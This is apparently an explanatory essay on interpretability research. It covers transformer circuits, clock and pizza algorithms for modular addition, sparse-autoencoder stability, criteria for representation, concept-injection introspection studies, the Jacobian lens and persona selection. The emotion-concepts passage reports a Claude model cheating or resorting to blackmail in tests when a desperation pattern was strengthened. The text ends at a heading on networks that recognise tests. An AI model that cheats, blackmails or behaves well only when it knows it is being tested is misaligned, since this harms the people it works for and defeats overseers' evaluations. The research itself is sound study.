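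However, giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. A typical neuron had an activation of about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions, so setting it to zero changed it by about twenty times its normal variation. The network evidently depended on this nearly constant signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about a particular country or capital.

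Random neurons are therefore too weak a control for a claim about content. Researchers also need to insert values from other questions of the same kind. In that check on the two-step questions, values from unrelated questions also greatly reduced the preference for the right answer, so part of the original effect was general disruption.

These are pilot results from small networks, with at most 11 two-step questions per network. The 12 neurons were preselected, so a "smallest subset" is the smallest only within that group. Even so, finding two separate subsets that work shows that neither is the only one.

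### What it means for a circuit to cause a behaviour

Saying that a circuit causes a behaviour may mean that the behaviour stops without the circuit. Removing any one of the 75 copying circuits reduced the network's accuracy to at most 1 in 225, so each circuit as a whole was necessary in this sense. This doesn't show that each connection is necessary, because the circuits share a core and removing any of them removes that core. The result also applies only to the removal method the researchers used. The capital-city neurons seemed important when set to zero but unimportant when given values from another question.

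An intervention may show that a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, but this depends on what the rest of the network still supplies. In the test of the indirect-object circuit, the MLPs kept working, and the averages that replaced the other heads' outputs preserved the grammar of each sentence. The 87 per cent therefore measures the 26 heads together with that help. Four neurons can also be enough to change an answer from "Scar" to "Simba" without being enough to produce either name on their own.

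Testing a single circuit cannot show that it is the only one for a behaviour. Researchers have to look for other circuits, as Méloux and colleagues did exhaustively in their XOR networks. In a large network, researchers can search only some of the possibilities, so they usually cannot claim that the circuit they found is the only one. If several circuits turn out to share a core, as in the copying task, that core is a better candidate for the mechanism than any one of the circuits.

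A claim about new inputs needs its own tests, and it can pass them even when the circuit is incomplete. The indirect-object circuit relies on finding the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues predicted that the network would make more errors if both names occurred twice. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The network gave the wrong name the higher probability in 23 per cent of these passages, compared with 0.7 per cent of ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

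Wang and colleagues had used the circuit to predict a weakness correctly, but the circuit didn't fully explain what happened inside the network. The S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which was absent from the sentences used to find the circuit.

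## Do separately trained networks share mechanisms?

Researchers found the circuit for identifying indirect objects in one network, GPT-2 small. A theory in Giere's sense defines a kind of system, so it should also let researchers identify other networks of that kind. Many researchers hope that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, an idea they call the universality hypothesis.

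### Kinds and labels

A group of networks is a kind if knowing that a network belongs to it lets us predict things about the network that nobody has tested yet. Networks trained on a Tuesday are a group but not a kind, because we can't infer anything else about a network from the day it was trained. Mirror-cancelling detectors are a kind. Once somebody has checked that a network's weights cancel in mirrored pairs, they can work out which rows it will get wrong if one weight changes sign.

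A kind also has to exclude some networks that solve the task, because a description that fits all of them adds nothing beyond the fact that they solve it. "Networks that detect symmetry" includes even a network with a separate hidden unit for each symmetrical row, so knowing that a network belongs to this kind lets us predict its answers but not how it computes them.

One way to find such a kind is to test what stays the same under other conditions, which is the last step Hu and colleagues recommend. Researchers have done this most extensively for a simple form of arithmetic.

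### Adding remainders by turning a circle

In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number n. Clocks use n = 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does such sums. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call its method the clock algorithm. For 10 + 3 with n = 12, it works like this:

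1. **Place the numbers on a circle.** Each step is 360/12 = 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3.
2. **Add the angles.** The cosine of the total angle is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and its sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of 30°.
3. **Score every possible answer.** The score is the cosine of the angle between this point and the answer's position. It is 1 for the answer 1, 0.87 for 0 and 2, and −1 for 7, so the network answers 1.

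Zhong and colleagues used n = 59, so neighbouring numbers on the circle are only 6.1 degrees apart. On that circle alone, an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.994, almost as much as the right one. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different step sizes. If each step is 17 times as large, or about 104 degrees, an answer that is wrong by one scores only −0.24. Adding the scores from several circles gives the right answer a clearly higher total than any other.

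### The clock and the pizza

The clock algorithm multiplies values from the two inputs, which a transformer can do with its attention. Zhong and colleagues trained a network with constant attention, so it could not multiply this way. It still learned the task, using what they call the pizza algorithm.

This algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On the 12-hour circle, the midpoint for 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07) and the midpoint for 0 and 1 is (0.93, 0.25). Both lie in the direction 15°. All pairs with the answer 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and doubling the line's angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The lines for different answers divide the circle into slices, like a pizza.

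The midpoint of two numbers doesn't determine the answer when they are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint for 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint for 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. With n = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the right answer still scores lower when they are nearly opposite. In the clock algorithm, the distance between the numbers doesn't affect this score.

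The algorithms also differ in what happens if someone slightly moves one number's position. In the pizza algorithm only the midpoint matters, so moving either number has the same effect on the scores. In the clock algorithm the effects generally differ. Zhong and colleagues measured both properties, and also tested each network after removing all but its three main circles:

| Measure | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
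|---|---|---|
| Scores independent of distance (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Same effect from moving either number (−1 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

With only one circle left, the constant-attention network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero when the numbers were certain distances apart. The pizza algorithm's formula accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores on each of three circles, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

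By the earlier test, networks that use the pizza algorithm are a kind, because one measurement of them predicted another. Zhong and colleagues found that when a network's scores depended strongly on the distance between the two input numbers, moving either number nearly always had the same effect.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also varied the strength of attention, from constant attention to ordinary attention. Networks switched quite sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention grew stronger, and wider networks switched at greater strengths. Some networks seemed to use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

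Many networks fit neither description. Some arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks passed a strict test for circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the others for later study, so their two algorithms account for a minority of the networks they trained.

### One algorithm for both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

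The exact theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. The sum 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so on a 12-hour clock the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is therefore 1, the only number on both lists.

This doesn't work for 59, which is prime, but a network can do something similar with circles. Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network had one circle with steps 17 times the basic size. Numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours on that circle, because 7 × 17 = 119, one more than twice 59. The closest numbers to 10 are therefore 3, 17, 24 and 55. On another of its circles, with steps three times the basic size, the closest are 29, 30, 49 and 50. Only 10 is in both groups. Real networks use wider groups and add up scores instead of comparing lists, but several circles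 together single out one answer in much the same way.

This description does not fit every network that can do the sums. It would not fit one that memorised all 3,481 pairs, or one that arranged the numbers along a line. This weakens the objection that it is only a coarser description, which fits both algorithms because it leaves out their differences.

The abstract algorithm also led to a new prediction. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of n. By their formula, four circles chosen at random for n = 59 give at least an even chance that the right answer leads every other by more than 0.4. For n = 3,481 (59 squared), seven circles give the same chance of a lead of more than 0.7. The number of circles in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve, whether or not n was prime. For n = 66, which is not prime, networks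 tended to use circles that match its divisors, as we would expect from the exact theorem.

The simplest networks, which have one hidden layer and don't learn where to place the numbers, are an exception. They use every possible circle (29 for n = 59). Networks that have another layer or can learn the positions use only a few, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

A coarse description can itself be a discovery. The essay *Thoughts on learning mechanics* gives an example from physics. Magnets and boiling liquids are made of very different things, yet they behave alike near certain critical points because most of the small details stop mattering. The abstract algorithm is also a discovery, since it makes a prediction that could have failed. But it doesn't replace the narrower descriptions, because we can't use it to predict whether a particular network will be less confident about numbers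 that are far apart.

It is uncertain how far McCracken and colleagues' account extends beyond modular addition. Earlier researchers had proposed a different general algorithm for both modular addition and combining rearrangements of a list. Others then trained networks on rearrangements under the same conditions and found that the networks didn't work as proposed. McCracken and colleagues think their account fits both tasks, but they haven't tested the many related tasks in between.

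### Whether any network uses the clock

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that networks with ordinary attention and networks with constant attention use the same algorithm, and that the clock does not occur naturally.

Researchers downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the units in each network by the circle they used, and examined the total input to each unit. In the supposed clock network, these totals formed a filled disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do. The clock algorithm would have produced only the edge of the disc. The researchers also trained 703 networks with each of the two kinds of attention and recorded which pair of numbers each unit responded to most strongly. The patterns were very similar for both kinds.

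This is good evidence that both types begin the calculation in a similar way, especially since it includes the network Zhong and colleagues used as their example of a clock. It is weaker evidence that the whole algorithm is the same. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the effect of moving either number, the two types still differed strongly, at 0.78 on a scale where 0 means no difference and the most different designs in the study were 1.35 apart. Some units in the networks with ordinary attention also responded to the sum of the two angles, as the clock algorithm requires. These networks seem to combine a pizza-like first step with some of the multiplication Zhong and colleagues described.

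Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also propose a description that covers every design they studied. Two positions on circles together define a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and each network turns this torus into a circle of answers. Any network that places the numbers on circles and does modular addition correctly will fit this description, so it reveals little about the mechanism. The intermediate steps are more informative, because networks that receive the two numbers side by side keep the whole torus at first, while the others flatten it into a disc.

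### Features that change with the random seed

Nobody can write down a formula for most of what a language model does, so researchers often compare language models by starting from lists of features. These lists can differ even for a single network. Sparse autoencoders, which are used to find features, start training from random values set by a number called the seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier findings that two autoencoders with different seeds can learn substantially different features from the same activations.

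Researchers compare two lists of features by measuring the cosine of the angle between features' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as having a partner if the absolute value of its cosine with some feature in the other list is above 0.7.

Two lists can fail this test completely and still describe the same activations. Suppose one autoencoder finds three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space. Another finds these three:

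(2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3)

No feature in one list has a similarity above 0.67 to any feature in the other, so none has a match. But each list can describe every point in the space, so the two runs share the same space and differ in their choice of axes.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a similar pattern in real autoencoders. Features that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. Together, though, they occupied much the same subspaces across seeds. This overlap matters because the subspaces had fewer dimensions than the whole space, which any large enough set of features would fill.

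The experiments changed the autoencoder but kept the network fixed, so they show a limit of the tool and don't establish whether separately trained networks have the same features. But they affect how researchers should define a kind. If a definition requires a particular unstable feature, the same network might meet it with one autoencoder seed and fail it with another. A definition based on stable features or on a subspace avoids this problem.

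The same applies to circuits, because in the studies that Hu and colleagues cite, the algorithms largely stayed the same across training, tasks and network sizes while the components changed. A definition of the indirect-object mechanism should therefore mention heads that copy the remaining name, but not where those heads are.

### Do networks converge on the same representations?

Some researchers claim more broadly that as networks improve, their activations as a whole become more alike. Units in two networks don't usually correspond, so researchers compare relationships between inputs. For example, they check whether the activations for "cat" and "dog" are close together, and far from those for "bridge", in both networks.

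Simon and colleagues review evidence of similarities between networks with different random starting points, widths, architectures and training objectives. Perhaps most surprisingly, Huh and others found in 2024 that better language models have activations more like those of networks trained on images. Image generators with different architectures can also produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

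A 2026 paper by Gröger and others, cited by Simon and colleagues, found that the apparent convergence between networks depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity. Simon and colleagues also note that in some simple settings, random features become similar just because there are so many of them, as averages do in large samples. Researchers therefore need null controls with random networks here too.

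Two networks may use different mechanisms even when their representations really are similar. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues studied both placed numbers on circles but used those circles differently.

### A theory of training

If separately trained networks are alike, the reason may be their training method or their training data. Simon and colleagues propose "learning mechanics", which would be a theory of the training process. They want it to be mathematical, start from first principles, and make predictions that experiments can test. It should give a single account of training, representations and final weights that is simple, useful to engineers, and explicit about where it stops working.

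They give five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- Some simplified networks have exact mathematical solutions.
- Networks often become easier to analyse if one imagines them as infinitely large.
- Simple laws relate some of the overall quantities in training.
- Researchers can separate the effects of settings such as the learning rate.
- Different networks show many of the same patterns.

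One of the simple laws concerns how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is ½ × s × w², where s is the sharpness. The slope is s × w, so each training step multiplies w by 1 − η × s, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, and its size shrinks towards 0, where the loss is lowest. If s is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, and its size grows without limit. The boundary between shrinking and growing is s = 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

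Training does not necessarily fail when a real network crosses this boundary. In three different architectures trained on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness typically rose to about 2/η and then stayed near it while the loss kept falling. Theorists have since explained why the sharpness stops rising there, but they don't fully know why it rises.

### Objections to learning mechanics

*Quick paper review*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, finds the proposed uses weak and argues that the theory has mostly explained facts people already knew. It says the main exception is a method for choosing settings on a small network and transferring them to a large one, which researchers could also have found by experiment or with toy models. Simon and colleagues answer such doubts by arguing that theories of small parts of deep learning are already useful, even though nobody has a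 theory of a whole language model.

Another objection is that the explanation lies mainly in the data. Very different architectures can perform about equally well, which suggests that they exploit some regularity in the data. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary and include one in their programme. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* welcomes the programme but says its author has yet to find a satisfying theory of data.

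There may also be no single theory to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats deep learning theory as a set of partly overlapping programmes, each with its own assumptions. For example, a theorem about very wide networks whose features hardly change during training may explain why training succeeds but not how a network learns its features.

The most important objection for interpretability in *Quick paper review* is that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network". Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit. They expect their physics-like theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, which they leave to interpretability.

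For modular addition, theorists have proved that a simple one-layer network gives the right answer its largest lead over the wrong ones when it uses every possible circle. This helps to explain why networks that learn modular addition use circles at all. A theory of training might also explain why constant attention favours the pizza algorithm.

But networks with the same code and data can end up with different circles, which affect which sums are hardest. In the constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues studied, the circle with 17-fold steps helps least with numbers that differ by 26 or 33, because they sit nearly opposite each other on it. The circle with threefold steps helps least with numbers that differ by 10 or 49. Someone has to look inside the network to learn that it uses those circles.

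## Claims that a network represents, plans, introspects or feels

Researchers can describe in exact mathematical terms how a network does modular addition, but for language models they often use words from psychology and write that a network represents a noun, plans a rhyme or notices a thought. These words can suggest more than an experiment supports. "Represents" is the most basic, since a network can't plan a rhyme unless something inside it stands for the rhyme.

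### Harding's criteria for representation

People in machine learning often call any activation a representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) looks for a stricter sense that can help explain behaviour. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation can be true only if BERT's activations represent parts of speech. Harding uses the same three criteria for representation as Geiger and colleagues: the activations carry information about the property, the network uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

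A probe tests whether a network's activations carry information, such as a word's part of speech. If a probe gives "waltzes" a 95 per cent chance of being a verb and a 5 per cent chance of being a noun, its uncertainty is 0.29 bits, on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (evenly split). To test whether BERT uses the information, researchers take sentences that it judges correctly, change the activations until the probe is nearly undecided, and check whether BERT's judgements get worse. To test whether the activations can misrepresent a word, they push the activation for "waltzes" towards "noun" and check whether BERT now accepts the sentence.

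Both interventions are hard to do properly. The later layers may use the activations differently from the probe, so Harding requires the change to work on every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. Deciding which probes qualify is an open problem. The change must also leave other information intact. In "The man with the children waves at us", a careless change to the information about number might also scramble the information about sentence structure, and BERT could then predict the wrong verb for that reason.

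In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) accepts the first two criteria with some changes but objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from one station to one shopping centre. This is a good objection to general claims. A researcher who has tested a network on one grammar exercise can say that it represents grammatical number in that exercise, but needs to test it on other tasks to support a broader claim.

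Yetman also rejects the criterion that a representation must be capable of error, arguing that accuracy doesn't explain success by itself. A map that shows only the highways correctly is as useful as a perfect map to a driver who stays on highways, and people who misread a perfect map can still get lost. But the highway map misrepresents the side streets, so the example doesn't show that something could represent a city without being able to get it wrong.

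Yetman's main opponents hold that language models only retrieve memorised patterns, as if from a huge table. One experiment against this view gave a language model sixty colour codes with their names and asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. The researchers then rotated all the colours, so that every pairing of code and name was new but the distances between colours stayed the same. The model then scored 36 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when they shuffled the pairings at random. Memorised pairings can't easily explain this result. Yetman still thinks success on new cases only suggests representation, and researchers need interventions to investigate it.

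### Propositional interpretability

Most of the features that researchers find stand for single concepts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that finding concepts isn't enough to understand what a system is doing. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a network represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when a network represents a whole statement, that statement could be a goal, a belief or something supposed for the sake of argument. Philosophers call such attitudes to statements propositional attitudes, and Chalmers wants researchers to identify them.

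The long-term aim is a "thought log". For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then the judgement that moving the queen to f8 will probably win, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers finds that current methods provide only parts of such a log:

| Method | What it can provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing where a fact affects the output | The place where "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" matters | It handles one fact at a time |
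| Probes | Whether a statement holds, such as "there is a black piece on e4" | Someone must already know the true answers |
| Sparse autoencoders | A long list of concepts that nobody chose in advance | How the concepts combine into statements |
| The network's written reasoning | Whole sentences, sometimes including goals | The sentences may not match the computation |

A network's "belief" may be far from a person's. After researchers edited a network to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

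One objection is that AI systems have no minds and so have no beliefs or goals. Chalmers answers by using these terms broadly enough that even a thermostat has a goal in some sense, which may be enough for predicting behaviour. Researchers can then proceed without settling whether AI has a mind, but each finding is weaker, because a goal in this broad sense is no evidence of anything like human wanting.

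Another objection is that the algorithm alone could predict everything the system does. Chalmers agrees that the algorithm will often predict better, but thinks it may be too complicated for people to follow and may not explain why the system acted. The person with the calculator had the same difficulty with the symmetry network.

A third objection is that content may depend on the world outside the network. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where another substance looks and behaves like water. People there mean that substance by "water", even if their brains are just like ours. By the same reasoning, two identical networks in different surroundings could represent different things, so nobody could read the content from the weights and activations alone. Chalmers suggests either including facts about the surroundings or using descriptions that fit both places, such as "the clear liquid around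 here". The second option seems good enough for most practical purposes.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and traced how it wrote a rhyming second line. Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the line ended in "habit" instead.

A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), repeated the idea on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different tool. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and a pattern for "fight" was already present at the start of that second line. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced this pattern with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme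 changed as well.

This supports the claim that a value representing a later word influences the words before it. It counts against the simplest alternative, that the network writes most of the line before selecting a rhyme. The network plans if planning means only preparing an output in advance and adjusting earlier steps to fit it.

The result for "morning" may still have a more modest explanation: "light" and "morning" often occur together, so the pattern for "light" could make "morning" more likely in any text, whether or not the line is meant to end in "light". Researchers could test this by putting the same pattern into prose that doesn't rhyme. Neither result shows that the network compared several complete lines or had rhyming as a goal in Chalmers's sense.

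### Detecting an injected concept

When a chatbot says what it is thinking, it may only be imitating the way people talk about their thoughts. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore changed the thought and checked whether the report changed too. Lindsey recorded a network's activations for a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a direction that stands for bread. Lindsey then told the network that a researcher might inject a thought, added this direction to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

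At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one. Injecting a random direction at greater strength led to claims of detection in only 9 of 100 trials.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state, doesn't rely on reading the network's own earlier output, and comes from an internal representation of being in that state. A network with only a tendency to say "bread" might answer "I am thinking about bread" without meeting the last condition. Lindsey therefore asks the network whether there is an injected thought, because a tendency to say "bread" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey treats the result as indirect evidence that the last condition is met, but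 says the experiments don't demonstrate it.

One rival explanation is that an injection makes any "yes" more likely. Lindsey found no such effect with questions like "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found it in small networks, where it entirely explained the apparent detections. The result for Opus 4.1 survives this objection, but similar answers from a small network may not show that it detected the injection.

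Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, accept that some networks detect injections but argue that the networks don't detect which concept was injected. They tested 821 concepts on two large open networks, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each result, Qwen detected 53.9 per cent of the injections but correctly named only 13.9 per cent of the concepts. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". If Qwen had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer, so "apple" looks more like a default.

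They also asked Qwen absurd questions during injections. At one layer and strength, it answered "yes" in 29 per cent of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often when asked about its own injected thought, so there is still some real detection. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether another network had received an injection, and there the "yes" is probably a response to the wording.

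The evidence on naming is mixed. Lederman and Mahowald found that correct names became much rarer when the injection stopped before the answer began, which suggests that the injection often produces the name by pushing the network to say the word. But when Gurnee and colleagues injected concepts only into the user's message, Sonnet 4.5 named the right one in most trials, so its report can apparently depend on a concept that was present earlier. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also removed the injection before asking about it. When the prompt included a document explaining how a network might detect injections, the network detected 39.9 per cent of them, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent. Without the document, injections had almost no effect on the answer.

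*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that even accurate detection might come from sensitivity to something irregular rather than from a network's representation of its own state. A spellchecker marks an odd word without representing anything about itself. The best-supported claim is that a disturbance in the activations of some large networks can cause them to report it. The evidence that they represent the disturbance as a thought of their own is much weaker.

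### Turning activations into words

Researchers can also try to read a network's activations without asking the network about them. The simplest tool, the logit lens, applies the network's final step to activations from a middle layer, as if they came from the last layer, to get a score for every token. This works poorly in early layers, which encode information differently from the last layer.

Gurnee and colleagues corrected for the difference with the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how small changes there affect the last layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

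scores = U × J × h

where h is the activation, J is the average effect of that layer on the last, and U converts the result into a score for each token. The average matters because a direction may push towards "spider" for reasons peculiar to one sentence. If it raises the score for "spider" by 2 in one context and lowers it by 2 in another, the effects cancel out. If it raises the score by 0.5 almost everywhere, the lens lists "spider". The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the network say, now or later.

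Another kind of tool produces whole sentences. Researchers copy an activation from one prompt into another that invites a description, such as "Sure, I'll summarize your message", and let the network continue. The result is easier to read than a list of words, but more of it may be invented, because it depends on what the network would normally write after such a prompt as well as on the inserted activation.

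### Whether the words come from the network's state

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens lists "spider" at middle layers, although the word isn't in the prompt or the answer. But anyone could have guessed "spider" from the prompt alone. A sensible readout is therefore weak evidence that a tool's output reflects the network's activations, especially if a language model writes the readout.

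A better check is to make the network's internal state disagree with the prompt. Researchers could put the pattern for "ant" into the network while the prompt still mentions webs. A tool that reads the state should report an ant, while one that relies on the prompt should report a spider. Researchers could also insert activations from unrelated prompts to see whether the tool gives the same description regardless of the activations.

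Even an accurate readout may describe something the network doesn't use. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Sonnet 4.5, its answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, swaps like this produced the matching new answer in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "ant" pattern might have contained a little of the answer "6", which would make the result less interesting. If so, exchanging the middle step and exchanging the answer should take effect at the same depth in the network, but exchanging the middle step took effect earlier. This is much stronger evidence than getting the network to name a different sport by exchanging "soccer" for "rugby". Some effect on the output words is almost guaranteed there, because the lens finds directions by their effect on words.

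The exchanges also had limits. With a Spanish passage, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed the famous author the network named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the network still wrote fluent Spanish. The language's name appeared in the readout during both tasks, but it affected only the choice of author.

Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that the lens finds a "global workspace", after a neuroscientific theory that information becomes available for reasoning and speech when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. As evidence, they split the patterns for various concepts into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of a typical pattern's variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the network's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials,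 compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists associated with the theory, find several close similarities to the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a transformer has no obvious equivalent of the brain's separate processors or its feedback loops.

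A word missing from the lens's readout is poor evidence that the concept is absent, because the lens can directly express only concepts that have a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text gave very noisy measurements that spoiled the average. Their improved version mostly discards these and also filters out spurious words. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an unsuccessful attempt to use the lens on a much smaller network.

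### Emotion concepts

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a Claude model has internal patterns for emotion concepts, including desperation. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to cheat or resort to blackmail in tests. This supports the claim that the pattern affects behaviour somewhat as desperation affects people. But a network also needs a concept of desperation to write about desperate people, and strengthening the pattern may simply make the network write what such a person would do.

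Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a record of choices between A and B that ended in A. They told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. It chose A when told it was happy and B when told it was sad. The lens listed words like "repeat" in the first case and "switch" in the second, and exchanging these patterns reversed the choice. Because the researchers exchanged the strategy, the result shows that the strategy controlled the choice, but not that a feeling did. The words "happy" and "sad" were in the prompt, and a network could use them as information without being in either state.

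After certain injections, Opus 4.1 also claimed to have an emotional response to the injected concept, though nobody had asked it about feelings. Lindsey warns that such details may be made up, because the experiment tested only whether the network detected the injection and named the concept.

### The network and the character

An author can write a convincing account of grief without grieving. Language models learn from text by many people, and to predict it they must imitate many different speakers. This gives "simulation" a second sense, in which the network simulates a speaker and users talk to that simulated speaker.

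Anthropic's persona selection model, proposed in 2026, builds on this idea. In this model, a network first learns to produce many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Much of what a chatbot does would then follow from the Assistant's traits. "Claude is sad" could be true of the character in the way "Hamlet is sad" is true in the play.

Some evidence fits this view. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that networks detected injected concepts best when producing an assistant character that later training had shaped. Lindsey found that networks without such training gave many false alarms and didn't succeed at the task overall. Gurnee and colleagues compared a network before and after this training. Afterwards, patterns for the assistant character's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared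 while the network was still reading the user's message.

The main objection is that a network may contain more than its characters. Haiku's addition features, for instance, were also active in a list of references, where no character was speaking. When Sonnet 4.5 played someone other than Claude, the lens listed "fictional", so something in the network distinguished that role from its usual one. A supporter can reply that this was still the Assistant, playing a part. Critics can answer that if every result is attributed to some character, the persona selection model predicts very little. It is more useful when its predictions could turn out to be false, for example that a behaviour will disappear when the network produces a different speaker.

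The same test can help classify a pattern for panic. If the pattern is active whenever anyone in a conversation panics, including the user or a person in a story, it belongs to the network's general knowledge of emotions. If a separate pattern is active only when the Assistant is in trouble, and it changes only what the Assistant does, the case for calling it a state of the Assistant is stronger. Lindsey lists as an open question how far networks bind internal states to the Assistant in particular. Until someone answers that for a given pattern, "the network represents panic" is a safer description than "Claude is panicking".

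### Function and experience

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "consciousness". Information is access-conscious if a system can use it in reasoning, speech and deliberate action. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to be in pain. Claims about access are functional, so interventions can support them. If an intervention that replaces "spider" with "ant" changes both what a network reports and what it concludes, that is direct evidence that the information was available for both. Lindsey thinks the introspection results could count as evidence for a form of access consciousness, and Gurnee and colleagues study only access.

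Claims about experience need a further premise about what experience requires. Higher-order theories hold that a conscious state requires a representation of that state, so under these theories it matters a great deal whether a network represents its own thought or merely detects an irregularity. Theories that tie experience to living tissue would make an experiment testing this difference irrelevant. Chalmers thinks a log of conscious states would be harder to build than a log of goals and beliefs, because it would need a scientific theory of how physical or computational states give rise to experience.

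An intervention can therefore support the claim that a network has a property which some theory says experience requires, but it can't show that the theory is true. The network's statements about its own feelings don't settle whether it feels anything, because the text it learned from is full of people describing their feelings, and it could produce such descriptions either way.

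## What use at AI companies shows

AI companies can use findings about what a network computes without deciding whether it feels anything. For example, before they release a network, they want to know whether it behaves well in general or only when it recognises a test. Anthropic faced this question with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and partly answered it by changing the network's activations.

### Testing a network that recognises tests

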